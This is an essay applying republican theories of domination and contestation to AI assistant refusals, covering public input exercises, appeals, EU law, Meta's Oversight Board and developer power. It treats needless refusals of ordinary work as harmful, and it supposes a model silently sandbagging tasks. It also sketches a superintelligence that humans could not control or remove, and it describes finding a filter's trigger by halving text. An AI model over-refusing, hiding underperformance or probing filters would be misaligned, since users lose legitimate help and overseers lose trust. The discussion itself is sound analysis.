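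*Republican Freedom, Popular Control, and Collective Action* (Ingham and Lovett 2019) gives a simple model of domination, in which someone who can block another person's choice will do so if the value *v* he places on stopping her exceeds the cost *c* of blocking her. Laws protect her by raising *c*. If locking a housemate in her room means years in prison, only a deranged person would do it, and people can usually ignore the possibility that their housemates are deranged. For a developer, *c* is often close to zero, since the developer loses very little by refusing one more kind of harmless request. A law that required certain refusals would therefore need to penalise needless ones too.

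Voters wouldn't have to decide for themselves how cautious a filter should be. Ingham and Lovett think that legal constraints or other oversight often suit judges and central bankers better than popular control does, and the same could be true of a regulator that made this decision.

Simpson argues that giving the public control creates a deeper problem, because people strong enough to check the state are also strong enough to gang up on any individual. He imagines a Dalit (a member of the castes once called untouchable) drawing water from a village well after all his neighbours have given up their prejudice. They could still attack him together, and only their change of heart protects him, which by Pettit's own standards isn't enough. Pettit replies that the public can act together only on the few plans the constitution gives it, such as electing representatives, and that none of these is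 a plan for persecuting a particular person. Similarly, drivers jointly avoid collisions by following the rules of the road, but those rules don't enable them to attack cyclists together.

This reply is more convincing about a nation than about a village, where people can easily form a mob without a constitution. Still, it suggests that the public should control refusals through general laws rather than by voting on whom an assistant may help.

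### A thousand Americans

Developers have also tried asking the public directly. In 2023, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, ran an experiment in which about 1,000 Americans helped write a constitution for a chatbot, as Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* reports. A survey company sought a sample that matched American adults in age, gender, income and geography. But it invited only people who had recently talked and read about generative AI, because participants in unscreened pilots had been confused and had written off-topic statements.

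The organisers supplied 21 statements to start with. Participants added 1,127 and cast 38,252 votes, about 34 per person. The Collective Intelligence Project then removed statements it considered hateful, irrelevant, repetitive or impossible to carry out, which left 275. One of the removed statements would have restricted people with a criminal record from using AI. If the public had adopted that rule, it would have done roughly what Simpson fears. Removing it was probably right, but the Collective Intelligence Project didn't answer to the participants.

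The voting revealed two groups with different opinions, and the organisers kept only statements that had enough support in both. They left out one statement that put the common good above individual rights and another that put individual liberty above collective welfare. They merged similar statements among the rest and reworded them as instructions for training. Leaving out both statements was a sensible way to avoid taking sides, but it also left out the question of when an assistant should refuse one person for the sake of others.

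Anthropic trained two small research models, one on the public's constitution and the other on Anthropic's own. The two constitutions shared about half their ideas. The models did equally well on tests of language and mathematics, and people found them equally helpful and harmless. The model trained on the public's constitution showed less bias in all nine social categories tested, especially disability and physical appearance. None of these tests covered refusals meant to protect self-government.

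The public version of Claude at the time kept the constitution that Anthropic's employees had put together. When the company released Claude 3 in March 2024, it said it had added one principle from the research, about respect for disability rights. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth et al., 2024), an academic paper on the experiment, reports a growing consensus that developers should not be the only ones who decide how models behave. In this case, other people supplied many of the ideas, but Anthropic decided whether and how to use them.

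### Nineteen countries

OpenAI's 2025 exercise covered more countries and concerned the Model Spec, the rules that the company actually uses. About 1,000 people in 19 countries took part, about a third of them in the United States. Without reading the Model Spec, each person looked at 5 to 20 prompts on sensitive subjects, ranked four possible answers to each prompt and explained the ranking. An AI model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

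Researchers and AI models turned the disagreements into proposed changes. After an internal review, OpenAI adopted some, put off others and set aside the rest. It didn't check with the participants that the final proposals reflected what they had meant, and it acknowledged that a process with so many automated parts might not provide enough legitimacy.

It also warned that it was less likely to adopt proposals to change rules higher in its hierarchy. Users can't override the rules at the top, and a protective refusal would have to be one of those rules to stop the aide. The public therefore had the least influence over the kind of rule that the council case needs.

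OpenAI had reason to be cautious, because participants considered one prompt at a time and may not have thought about wider effects, such as large-scale political persuasion. Anyone deciding what the assistant should do about the aide would have to consider such effects. But this justifies giving participants more time and information, as OpenAI partly recognises, rather than letting the company keep the final decision.

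The 80% figure may mean that the Model Spec already suits most people fairly well, but it doesn't mean that they control it.

OpenAI has funded outside teams to try other methods. Its *Democratic inputs to AI grant program update* describes one that let people spread voting tokens across several statements to show how strongly they felt about each. Many of the teams found that opinions changed often, sometimes from day to day. Perhaps people hadn't thought much about the questions before. But if their views really do change that quickly, a single survey can't guide a company's rules for long.

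### Influence without control

The participants in these exercises had some influence, since both companies changed something as a result. But they couldn't choose the questions, insist on another round or make a company adopt a proposal. The publicity for an earlier project described this limited role fairly openly. According to OpenAI Forum's *Shaping artificial intelligence through collective intelligence*, a 2023 pilot in which members of the American public ranked the risks of AI would "inform" model evaluations and release criteria.

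A defender of the surveys could say that a representative sample stands in for the public, so the public controls any rules that follow the sample's views. Pettit makes a similar argument about assemblies chosen by lot. People set up such an assembly because they expect it to reflect their views, and they would have set it up differently if they had expected otherwise. *Democracy setup and control* (2007) objects that people have no further influence over the assembly once they have set it up. Dzoba reports that Pettit himself prefers elected representatives, who have to respond to voters. Pettit's defence of assemblies doesn't fit the companies' surveys, because the developers, rather than the public, set them up and can stop them whenever they like.

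The outcry over Fable arguably came closer to control, because the critics used their influence to get a particular result. But some of them were well-known programmers and writers, who had far more influence than an ordinary user.

The public would have control only if something compelled the company. A legislature could require developers to follow rules that a citizens' assembly had drafted and voters had approved. A developer could also sign a contract giving an outside body the final say on certain refusals, though that body would have to answer to the public. Neither company's exercise included anything like this.

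### People with no vote

A voter in Nairobi would have no more say over an American law about refusals than over an American regulator. Pettit's theory gives her little ground for complaint, because his account of legitimacy concerns the power a state has over its own more or less permanent members. He thinks even foreigners who live in a country aren't under its monopoly power in the same sense as citizens, since they are formally free to leave. The American law would also legally bind the developer, not her. But Hamilton, following Pettit's early work, says that free people need some power in return over the institutions that govern their lives, and the Kenyan voter has none over Congress.

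The surveys did slightly more for people like her. OpenAI's included participants in Kenya, though only those who could read English. Anthropic's included only Americans.

Kenya could also pass its own law on what assistants must and must not refuse there, and she would share control of that law with other Kenyan voters. A developer might withdraw instead of complying, and it would lose much less by leaving Kenya than by leaving the United States.

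For the council refusal, it also matters which public has control. Suppose the town that wants an emergency override for floods is in Kenya, where the plan is lawful and the residents have voted for it. An assistant trained in California might refuse to help because the plan resembles a seizure of power. A company the residents cannot vote out would then have obstructed their decision. They would control the refusal only if the developer accepted their vote as decisive, and at present nothing obliges it to.

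## What would it take for users to contest a refusal, and can they?

Even a public that controlled the rules on refusals would sometimes choose a bad rule, and software would sometimes apply a good one to the wrong person. Pettit expects much the same of governments. Officials will need some discretion in even the most carefully designed state, and he thinks the only way to keep them from using it against people's interests is to let ordinary citizens challenge what they do. Barros (2023), in *O modelo de democracia contestatória de Philip Pettit*, explains this with Pettit's comparison to publishing. Voters are like indirect authors, because they choose the people who make a government's decisions. Someone who challenges a decision is more like an editor, who didn't write the text but can demand changes or reject it. Users don't write an assistant's rules, but they could have something like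 an editor's power over those rules.

### Grounds, a channel and a forum

In the sixth chapter of *Republicanism*, Pettit sets out three conditions for contesting official decisions. Officials must decide in a way that gives people a basis for objecting, people must have a channel for their objections, and a forum must be able to hear those objections and settle on a response. In his own summary of the book, *Sommario per punti* (2000), Pettit calls a democracy of this kind deliberative, inclusive and responsive. It is deliberative if officials decide on grounds of common interest, which gives critics something to argue with, and inclusive if people from every part of the community can object. It is responsive if objections get an adequate hearing, which he says need not be a popular one, though a hearing does not entitle anyone to win.

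Pettit (2001), in *Deliberative Democracy and the Case for Depoliticising Government*, adds that the state should always have to give reasons. A citizen can then object that the reason doesn't concern the common good, or that it does but doesn't support the decision. The clerk repairing the council's voting system would make the second objection. He agrees that an assistant shouldn't help anyone override the council in secret, but says he isn't doing so. The voter would make the first, since she knows the rule covers her request but thinks it is a bad rule. A complaints procedure that only corrected mistakes in applying rules would help only the clerk.

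The forum could be a court, a tribunal, a parliamentary committee or just a public gathering, as long as it can review the decision "fairly and effectively". For a refusal, Pettit's conditions come down to five things:

- notice that the system has refused or weakened the request
- a stated reason
- a hearing before a person, preferably one who is independent of the developer
- power to reverse the refusal
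- some effect on later cases, so that the next user doesn't have to start again

Pettit wrote these conditions for governments, and like his other tests, they matter less when people can easily go elsewhere. The housing applicant whose city chose her assistant therefore has a much stronger claim to a hearing than someone who wants a rude limerick and can ask another assistant for it.

### Arguing with the assistant

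Most people who object to a refusal do so in the chat, and this often works. For example, an assistant that refuses a question about poison may answer it once the user explains that it is for a novel. When the model has misunderstood a request, arguing with it is quicker than any appeal.

A user can argue with the model about a refusal, but their conversation isn't a forum in Pettit's sense. The model may reverse a refusal if it has misapplied the rule, but it can't change the rule, and it isn't independent of the developer who set it. If the model began giving way to voters with good arguments, the developer would probably regard this as a fault and train it out.

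The model may not be able to correct even a simple mistake. If a classifier stopped the request, the main model's explanation is a guess. Some of the evidence on arguing with a model is also discouraging. In Pattison and colleagues' study, models often recognised that a rule was bad and still refused, and in Campbell and colleagues' study, students got less help when they explained themselves. Even when a user gets a refusal reversed, the reversal usually applies only to that conversation.

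### What the companies offer

The main AI assistants now generally tell users when they refuse a request. Anthropic's constitution requires Claude to tell people what it can't help with so they can seek help elsewhere, but allows it to withhold the reason. The company also reversed its policy on Fable and made that model's limits on AI research visible. Since GPT-5, OpenAI has trained its models to explain their refusals and suggest safer alternatives. Programmers who call Google's Gemini models directly can get a code showing that a safety filter blocked the request, along with a broad category such as harassment.

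A user can object to a refusal by pressing a thumbs-down button. Anthropic's policy, as copied in ConductAtlas' *Anthropic Usage Policy* (2026), invites people to report "harmful, biased, or inaccurate" answers that way or by email. It isn't obvious that an unjustified refusal is any of the three. More importantly, nobody has to reply. The feedback may well improve the next model, but the user's complaint goes no further.

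Anthropic's *Safeguards warnings and appeals* describes how users can contest bans, suspensions and warnings, but offers no way to appeal against a single refusal. A banned user can log in to the banned account and fill out a form, after which the company's safeguards team can look into the case. Members of a suspended organisation can click "Request a review", and a user who thinks a warning was a mistake can send an email. In most cases, banned users can still export their data.

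OpenAI and Google also take appeals from people whose accounts they have closed, but the answer can be slow. In *Appeal for lifting AG ToS ban* (2026), a user of Google's coding tool Antigravity describes losing his account over a connection to another program, which he says he didn't use. After he appealed, he learned that he would have the account back within 24 to 72 hours, but more than 90 hours later he was still waiting. One user's story shows little about Google's usual speed. In his post, he promises to comply in future and "sincerely" asks the company to relent, rather than arguing that it was wrong, which is how people address someone whose decision they can't challenge.

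The figures below on Anthropic's bans come from the company's *Platform Security* (2025) and the page that replaced it, *System Trust and Reporting* (2025, updated January and July 2026).

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Overturned bans as a share of appeals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% |
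| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

In the first half of 2026, the number of bans rose almost eightfold and the number of successful appeals about 25-fold. Anthropic may have been banning more people by mistake or reviewing appeals more carefully, and the figures don't show which. They also don't show how many bans were wrong, because there was only about one appeal for every 29 bans. Many of the banned accounts with no appeal presumably belonged to spammers, and some to people who saw no point in filling out the form.

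No AI Lockout, a campaign for people who have lost access to AI accounts, cites some of these figures. It complains that a public post can sometimes make a company review a case again, while ordinary users have only "a form and silence". It wants every appeal to get a real review, a real reason and a way to regain access, which is most of the checklist. But these changes would apply only to bans, and a user whose request has been refused has no form to appeal with.

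### Exemptions for verified users

Companies have found more ways to let some users past the safeguards. Anthropic's *Safeguards*, an index of its help pages, lists a Cyber Verification Program, exceptions to the usage policy and a page on identity verification. In February 2026 OpenAI launched Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets security professionals who verify their identity do work that its filters might otherwise block. It had earlier announced a less restricted version of GPT-5 for vetted life-science organisations. Google's nearest equivalents are probably its trusted-tester schemes, which in 2025 gave selected organisations early access to an experimental cybersecurity model and a tool for generating scientific hypotheses.

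These programmes are useful because much of the harm from mistaken refusals falls on people with legitimate jobs in these fields, and verification deals with the problem that anybody can type "I am a biologist". But an exemption is a favour, even if the company grants it sensibly. The company writes the criteria, judges the applications and can withdraw access later. A rejected applicant can't require anyone else to review the decision. The rule stays the same for everyone outside the programme. That includes voters, for whom nobody runs a verification programme, and probably the town clerk who repairs a voting system once every few years and wouldn't think of himself as a security professional.

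Pettit allows for exemptions where no procedure for settling a dispute is credible to everyone. He says dissenters should then be able to secede or have the special status traditionally given to conscientious objectors. In many countries, a conscientious objector applies under criteria set by a legislature and can appeal a rejection. The army can't reject his application just because it wants him to serve. A verified-access programme would start to resemble this if its criteria were public and rejected applicants could appeal to someone whose decision the company had to accept.

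The same distinction applies when a company gives in to the public. Hoeksema's *A Republican Perspective on Digital Domination* (2025) describes how Twitter banned several journalists in December 2022, shortly after Elon Musk bought it, and restored their accounts after heavy criticism and a poll in which most voters wanted them back. The journalists got the right result, but Musk had decided to hold the poll, and nothing would have happened to him if he had ignored it. As Hoeksema puts it, he may take users' interests into account, "but he does not have to".

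### The Digital Services Act

European law already lets people contest some private decisions about speech. Under the Digital Services Act (DSA), the European Union's main law on online services, a social media company that removes a user's post must explain why and hear complaints. The table compares that user's position with that of people who use AI assistants.

| | A refused request to an assistant | A closed AI account | A removed post on a large platform in the EU |
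|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | Usual, by company policy | Usual | Required |
| Reason | Sometimes, in general terms | Often general | Required, including the facts, the rule and whether software made the decision |
| Hearing | None | An appeal to the company | A complaint that the platform can't leave to software alone, then an outside dispute body |
| Power to reverse | None outside the company | The company's | The platform must reverse a mistake, but the outside body can't force it to |
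| Effect on later cases | At the company's discretion | At the company's discretion | Mostly at the platform's discretion, though regulators can act on repeated failures |

According to EU figures, users have challenged about 165 million decisions through the platforms' own complaint systems since 2024, and the platforms have reversed about 30% of them. In the first half of 2025, the outside bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed, even though the platform had usually had a chance to reconsider already. People who go to an outside body are probably more confident of their case than most, so the 52% figure doesn't mean that half of all removals are mistakes.

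These duties mostly don't seem to apply to a chatbot's refusal. The duty to give reasons applies to services that store content their users provide, and the duties about complaints and dispute bodies apply to online platforms, which also spread that content to the public. A chatbot that declines to write something hasn't taken down anything the user published.

On August 31, 2026, ChatGPT came under the strictest part of the DSA, as a very large online search engine rather than as a platform. A service needs 45 million monthly users in the EU to qualify, according to Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026), and ChatGPT's search function had 159.1 million. By January 2027 OpenAI must comply with further duties, none of which gives an individual user a hearing. *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU* (Vermeulen and Lemoine, 2026)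 lists them as risk assessments, steps to reduce the risks, independent audits, access to data and transparency reports.

They also apply only to search. According to Stan (2026), in *Why the EU called ChatGPT a search engine, not a platform*, the designation covers the part of ChatGPT that retrieves information but not the conversational part. The platform label would have given users a right to complain, but Stan points out that it would also have given OpenAI some protection from liability for content. Regulators who want to give ChatGPT's users that right by the same route may therefore have to give OpenAI that protection too.

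Anthropic draws a similar line. Its *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers only the parts of Claude.ai that fall under the DSA. The company describes the trained behaviour and classifiers that produce refusals as protections that apply to parts of the service outside the law's scope. A court could disagree with Anthropic's reading of the law, particularly about a closed account or a document that a user has published through the service.

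Another European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, comes closer in its wording. It often lets people demand human intervention and contest the result when software alone makes a decision that affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. A refusal to tidy up an email doesn't meet that threshold, but one that made somebody lose her place on a housing list might, although she would probably do better to complain to the city than to the AI developer.

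### A company that built its own court

Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, went further than the law then required. Its Oversight Board, a panel that includes lawyers, journalists and former politicians, began taking cases in 2020. Meta funds the Board through a trust from which it can't freely withdraw money. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the Board to review a removed post, and Meta has promised to follow its ruling on that post unless doing so would break the law.

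By the end of 2021 the Board had received over a million appeals and decided 20 cases, ruling against Meta in 14 of them. A user's chance of getting a full decision was therefore about one in 50,000. But the Board also sent Meta a shortlist of 130 cases, and the company conceded that it had been wrong in 51 of them before the Board ruled on any. The prospect of outside review apparently made Meta examine its decisions more carefully. Pettit would have expected this. On his theory, it matters that decisions could survive a challenge, and people who know that a challenge may come have a reason to make decisions that would survive it.

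The Board has had less power over Meta's rules than over individual cases. Its wider recommendations don't bind Meta, which only has to respond to them. The Board repeatedly urged Meta to tell users which rule they had broken, and Meta began to do so more often. But in 2023, when the Board recommended suspending the accounts of Cambodia's prime minister, Hun Sen, over a video threatening his opponents, Meta removed the video, as it had to, and did not suspend the accounts. Meta also rewrote its hateful conduct policy in January 2025 without the usual consultation, and the Board later complained that it had acted hastily. A similar board for AI refusals could help the clerk, but it could offer the voter only a recommendation.

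Some of Pettit's critics would doubt even a board whose recommendations were binding. Barros reports Richard Bellamy's objection that Pettit trusts impartial experts too much. Experts have interests and prejudices, and when they disagree they usually settle it by majority vote, just as politicians do. Meta chose the Board's first co-chairs and helped choose its other early members. A panel of ethicists picked by a developer would be open to the same criticism, and users whose appeals it rejected might reasonably wonder why its opinion should count for more than theirs.

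None of the three AI companies appears to have set up anything comparable for refusals.

### What developers can say against all this

Developers have two serious objections. Detailed reasons for refusals would help people get around the safeguards, and there are far too many refusals for anyone to hear appeals.

The security objection is right about some reasons. If a developer told the mayor's aide that its filter had reacted to his phrase "without the council knowing", he would take the phrase out. But withholding the reason gives only limited protection, because the refusal is itself a clue. If one sentence out of sixteen is setting off a filter, someone who knows only whether each attempt failed can find it in four tries by submitting half of the remaining text each time. Real classifiers judge a request more as a whole, so the search would take longer, but a determined person could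 keep trying. The developer can protect itself better by watching for an account that sends the same request in pieces.

Taken to its conclusion, the objection would justify hiding refusals altogether, as Anthropic briefly did with Fable. A developer can instead state the general rule behind a refusal. Telling the clerk that the assistant won't help to override an elected body in secret gives him a reason he can dispute, and tells the aide nothing he couldn't have guessed. The exact trigger can stay confidential and still be open to challenge. In some British terrorism and deportation cases, the government relies on secret evidence, and a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate examines it on behalf of the person who isn't allowed to see it. Many critics object that the advocate can hardly discuss the evidence with her client, but the arrangement might work quite well for a software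 filter, where much less is at stake.

The scale objection depends on how many people would appeal. If an assistant receives a billion requests a day and refuses one in a thousand, it makes a million refusals a day. If users appealed 1% of them and each appeal took ten minutes to review, the company would need about 1,700 hours of work a day, or a little over 200 full-time reviewers. That is not many for a company that handles a billion requests a day, and Anthropic received about 2,200 ban appeals a day in the first half of 2026. All these numbers except Anthropic's are guesses. Few people will appeal when they can reword the question or try another assistant, but automated complaints could overwhelm the system. A reviewer would also have to read part of a private conversation, so she should do it only when the user asks.

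Pettit's theory doesn't require a hearing for every decision. Pettit (2024) recounts that ordinary Romans could appeal to officials called tribunes for protection against other officials, and in modern states he expects inspectorates and campaigning organisations to do much of the contesting on other people's behalf. Researchers who send the same requests to many models already do a little of this work for users, and can find patterns that no user could discover from her own refusals. So far, however, no developer has to act on what they find.

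The last item on the checklist gets easier at scale, because a developer that adjusts a cut-off after a successful appeal corrects it for everyone, while a judge who corrects a planning decision corrects only that one. The requirements of notice and a reason at the level of the rule survive both objections. So does the power to reverse, except perhaps for requests so dangerous that a single mistaken reversal could be a disaster. A right to an individual human hearing for every refusal does not survive. A fair compromise would keep hearings for cases where the refusal affects something serious and the user can't easily go elsewhere, and rely on sampling and outside inspectors for the rest.

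### The ballot case on appeal

Suppose the voter lives in the EU and has a week left to post her ballot. The assistant tells her that it doesn't choose candidates for people, which gives her notice of the refusal and a rough reason for it. She answers that she has read the manifestos, can't tell them apart, and would rather trust software than toss a coin. The assistant offers to compare the candidates on housing but again declines to choose one.

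A voter who is refused help with her ballot can press the thumbs-down button and write to the company, but the company doesn't have to answer before polling day, or at all. If the assistant is Claude, she can't use Anthropic's appeal form, because it requires logging in with a banned account. A banned user therefore has a better chance of a hearing than she does. The EU's Digital Services Act doesn't help her, since she has published nothing and wasn't using the search function. She can try a rival assistant, fill in the ballot herself or leave it unfilled.

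With a proper procedure, the refusal would come with a link to the rule and an explanation of whom it protects. The user would say whether she thought the rule didn't cover her request or shouldn't exist. Here she objects to the rule itself, so a member of the developer's staff couldn't settle the matter by checking that the model had followed it. The staff member would pass her complaint within a day or two to an outside panel, which would hear it together with similar complaints.

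The developer might give the panel two reasons for the rule. The first is that voters should keep control of their own votes. The panel would ask why a voter who understands this can't waive the protection, and unless the developer had a good answer, the panel would order it to let her switch the refusal off. The second is that it would endanger elections if a million people let one assistant choose for them. The panel would then ask whether other citizens had ever authorised the rule. If their legislature had passed it, the voter would lose, but could write to her representative about it. If not, the panel could give the developer until the next election to get that authority or drop the rule.

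Meanwhile, the panel could decide the easier cases that had arrived with hers, and tell the developer to let the assistant help blind voters mark the candidates they have already chosen. That ruling would apply to every blind voter from then on, including those who had never heard of the panel.

The panel lets users contest a refusal only if the developer has to obey its rulings. If the developer had set up the panel itself and could close it after an unwelcome ruling, the voter would only have been refused more politely and after a longer wait. A statute could prevent that, as could a contract that users could enforce in court. No law or contract now gives her such a panel, so she can't contest the refusal this way before she has to choose a councillor at the end of the week.

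## Does a protective refusal replace one form of domination with another?

A panel that could overrule developers would have power over what people can get from an assistant, so somebody would have to keep the panel in check. Republicans have faced the same problem with states for centuries, because they want a state strong enough to protect people from one another but also need something to protect people from the state. Pettit calls this the problem of guarding against the guardian, and says earlier republicans worried about it more often than about private masters.

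Republicans have to explain how a people can restrain a state without becoming a new master. A protective refusal raises the same problem on a smaller scale. An assistant may protect a town by refusing a request from the mayor's office, but nobody in the town can check the power of the developer that trained the assistant. If republicans can explain why the people are not a new master, the same explanation might show that the developer does not dominate the town.

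### Three masters and a slave

The usual republican answer is that the people guard the state and would resist it if it stopped listening to them. Simpson objects that a people strong enough to do this could also gang up on any one of its members, and that nothing outside the group would stop it.

Simpson imagines three masters, any two of whom could overpower a slave, though none could do it alone. Suppose one master wants to attack and the other two are too kind to join in. The slave is plainly at the mercy of the kind ones, since either could decide to join the attack. Now suppose all three are kind. Simpson thinks the slave is still unfree, because it would still be wise for him to try to please them. Also, only their kindness protects him, and republicans don't count kindness as protection.

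He argues that the people are in the same position as the three kind masters, and that nobody is free whether or not an unorganised group has power together. No citizen can overthrow a government alone, just as no single holidaymaker can form the human chain that pulls a swimmer out of the sea. If the people nevertheless have this power together before anyone has organised, so do the masters. If the masters don't have it, the people don't either, and the state dominates everybody.

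Kolodny reaches the same conclusion with a shorter argument. He thinks you would probably suffer interference if everybody else wanted to interfere with you. He adds that they wouldn't have to do it themselves, because they could stop checking the state and let it interfere.

### Strangers in the park

Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reply that people who could do something if they organised don't yet have the power to do it. Their example is a woman who jogs through the same park every evening. Any two people living nearby could attack her successfully, and two of them might each want to. But they can't do it at will unless each knows what the other wants and they share some obvious plan, such as a place to meet. Sounding out a neighbour is risky because most would be horrified. The two are therefore only a potential team, and the jogger doesn't need to flatter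 everyone who lives near the park.

Citizens of a healthy democracy can act together against a government that breaks the constitution, because they know others will back a protest and they have organisations and memories of past protests to draw on. They have no such understanding about persecuting one particular person. Lovett and Pettit think people who are good at resisting governments would probably turn on anyone who suggested it.

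In 2026 Pettit restated this reply by distinguishing two kinds of group. A plan-making agent has goals and works out how to pursue them as circumstances arise. A plan-taking team also has goals, but it has only a limited set of ready plans, each for a situation its members can recognise. The local council in his beach example is a plan-making agent, because it looks for dangers on the roads, in the schools and by the sea and decides what to do about them. The life-savers it hires are a plan-taking team, with one plan for a swimmer swept out to sea and another for a swimmer with cramp. Pettit thinks the people in a democracy resemble the life-savers, because they have no plan for attacking a fellow citizen. He answers Kolodny by saying that they also have no plan for everyone to give up their checks on the state at once.

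A group that has only set plans can still dominate people. The life-savers would dominate swimmers if one of their plans let them ban whoever they liked. The citizen's safety therefore depends on what the people's plans allow.

This reply is convincing about strangers in a park, but less so when the people involved all know one another. Lovett and Pettit admit that the slave might have good reason to fear his three masters, since any defiance could prompt them to organise. Yet they say the masters don't dominate him until they are able to act together, a distinction that may matter little to him.

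### A company makes its own plans

None of this helps a developer, because companies have managers who settle what the company is trying to do and can promote or sack people to get it done. Lovett and Pettit use the corporation as their example of a group with "an enduring will". A developer's staff can act together without first discovering that they share a secret wish and finding a place to meet. Anthropic's handling of Fable was plan-making in Pettit's sense. The company saw a risk, devised a hidden limit to deal with it, faced an outcry and devised a visible limit within two days.

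So the defense of the people does not extend to the company. A company's will has a narrower range than a slave-owner's, and Lovett and Pettit hold that a company can dominate people only in choices within that range. A developer can't stop its users from marrying or moving house, but its range includes whatever they rely on an assistant for, and this can grow without the developer doing anything new.

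Simpson's view might let a developer defend its own power, but the developer would have to give up its republican argument for refusing. Simpson concludes that no outside check can protect everybody from everybody, that freedom must therefore depend partly on other people's virtue, and that people with enough self-restraint don't threaten anyone's freedom. On that view, a company with sincere scruples might not threaten its users' freedom either. But if the developer argues that a secret override would make the townspeople unfree however kindly the mayor used it, it can't also argue that its own power is harmless because it means well.

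Legislation could make a developer more like the life-savers, at least in its refusals. If the developer could refuse only for reasons on a public list, and couldn't add to the list on its own, it would be following set plans that other people had approved.

### The developer or the model?

Pettit holds that an agent has a power to interfere only if it knows about that power. Developers know that they can retrain their models and close accounts, but they don't know about every habit a model has picked up in training. Presumably no developer knew that its models gave less help to students who explained themselves until Campbell and colleagues tested the models. On Pettit's account, that habit was a hazard for the students, but it gave developers no power over them until the developers found out about it and could choose whether to leave it in place.

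This result is odd because the students were no better off before the discovery than after it, and it seems to reward developers for not looking. As a partial answer, Pettit grants that an agent's hidden means of interfering will probably come to light, and he thinks people should worry about future domination in proportion to how likely it is.

Suppose a model began doing worse work on certain tasks without saying so, and its developer had neither set this limit nor noticed it.

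If the developer didn't decide to withhold the work, the model may be the one with the power. Pettit's recent definition of an agent covers any system that can reliably achieve a goal in varied circumstances, guided by its representations of them. Some AI systems probably qualify, so the argument that algorithms have no wills doesn't rule out domination by a model. But to dominate anyone, a model would also have to know that it could interfere, and be able to do so more or less at will. Secretly doing worse work wouldn't prove that a model met both conditions, and the developer could still retrain or withdraw it. For now, an essay in Lawfare seems right to locate "the real site of power" in the company that builds Claude and sells access to it, rather than in Claude.

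That would change if a model became too capable for anyone to control. Sparrow (2023), in *Friendly AI will still be our master*, starts from the computer scientist Marvin Minsky's remark that future computers might, if we were lucky, keep us as pets. Many researchers have tried to work out how to make a superintelligence, an AI far cleverer than people at almost everything, friendly. Sparrow replies that pets with kind owners are still pets. Following Pettit, he thinks power is compatible with freedom only if it is "hostage to reason", so that people can challenge how a ruler uses it and, as a last resort, remove the ruler, which nobody could do to a superintelligence.

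Sparrow doubts that an AI's builders could make it unable ever to want to harm people, and he doubts whether something with such limits would count as an agent at all. He also warns that if they permanently fixed its idea of people's interests, that idea might diverge from what people actually want.

This last warning applies to much weaker systems too. A refusal that nobody could remove would protect the town from the developer as well as the mayor's aide. But if the townspeople later voted to give one office emergency powers during floods, they couldn't remove the refusal either.

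Sparrow also suspects that funding helps explain why many people ask whether a superintelligence would be kind but few ask how much power it would have. He says many of those who ask about kindness are funded by organisations that already have a great deal of power over the people who use their products.

### Refusals that bind the developer too

Anthropic's constitution for Claude forbids it to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize illegitimate power. The relevant passage, quoted in the law review article *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, compares Claude to a soldier who refuses to fire on peaceful protesters and an employee who refuses to break antitrust law, and says this holds "even if the request comes from Anthropic itself." If Anthropic's official processes engaged in extreme misconduct, Claude is supposed to stop helping, but even then it is not supposed to lie, sabotage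 anything, or resist being retrained or shut down.

It is hard to say whether Claude's refusal of a request from Anthropic is an external check on the company's power. Pettit requires a check to come from outside the powerful agent, or else to disable that agent from within. The refusal doesn't depend on the scruples of Anthropic's executives when they make the request, and it could stop them at the time. But they can also have Claude retrained to comply.

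Soldiers' refusals are harder to remove than an AI's. A general who wants to fire on a crowd needs many soldiers, each of whom may refuse separately, and he can't quickly change their consciences. Every copy of a model has the same training, so if the company removes the refusal once, it can remove it from all of them.

Still, retraining the model requires people to prepare the examples, run the training and test the result, and any of them could resign or call a journalist. The refusal therefore makes it somewhat harder for Anthropic to misuse its own model, though less so as AI systems take over more of that work.

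The rules around the refusal are also loose. thezvi, in *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, points out that Anthropic hasn't said who can change the constitution or who must approve a change, although he thinks it is far too early to make it hard to amend. Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* says it was written for the company's mainline, general-access models and that some specialised models don't fully fit it. Those models may well refuse to help with a coup too, but a refusal built into one model can't bind a company that has another model without it. Integrity Institute's *Examining Constitutional AI* describes the constitution as a tool for training the model and not a source of legal liability.

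One of Simpson's examples suggests how to make the check external. He imagines a nuclear launch that requires a president, a defence minister and a military chief to turn their keys at the same moment. Similarly, a developer might be unable to remove certain refusals unless an outside body turned a second key. That body would then need a check of its own, and so on. Republicans have traditionally answered this problem with a mixed constitution, in which several centres of power check one another, rather than by looking for a final guardian who needs no guarding.

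Simpson also briefly mentions that machines might one day protect people without anybody intending it. An assistant would do this if it refused the aide automatically and nobody could change that, even by retraining it. The town would then depend on nobody's goodwill. At present, however, the assistant's developer can retrain it.

### When a government leans on a developer

A developer may also change its limits because a government wants it to. In January 2026 the US defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, told his department to put "any lawful use" terms into its AI contracts, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on a court opinion. Anthropic had relaxed its terms for national security work but still banned using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. On February 24 Hegseth gave the company three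 days to accept his terms, and it refused. In March the department formally declared Claude a supply-chain risk and ordered Anthropic's products out of its systems within 180 days.

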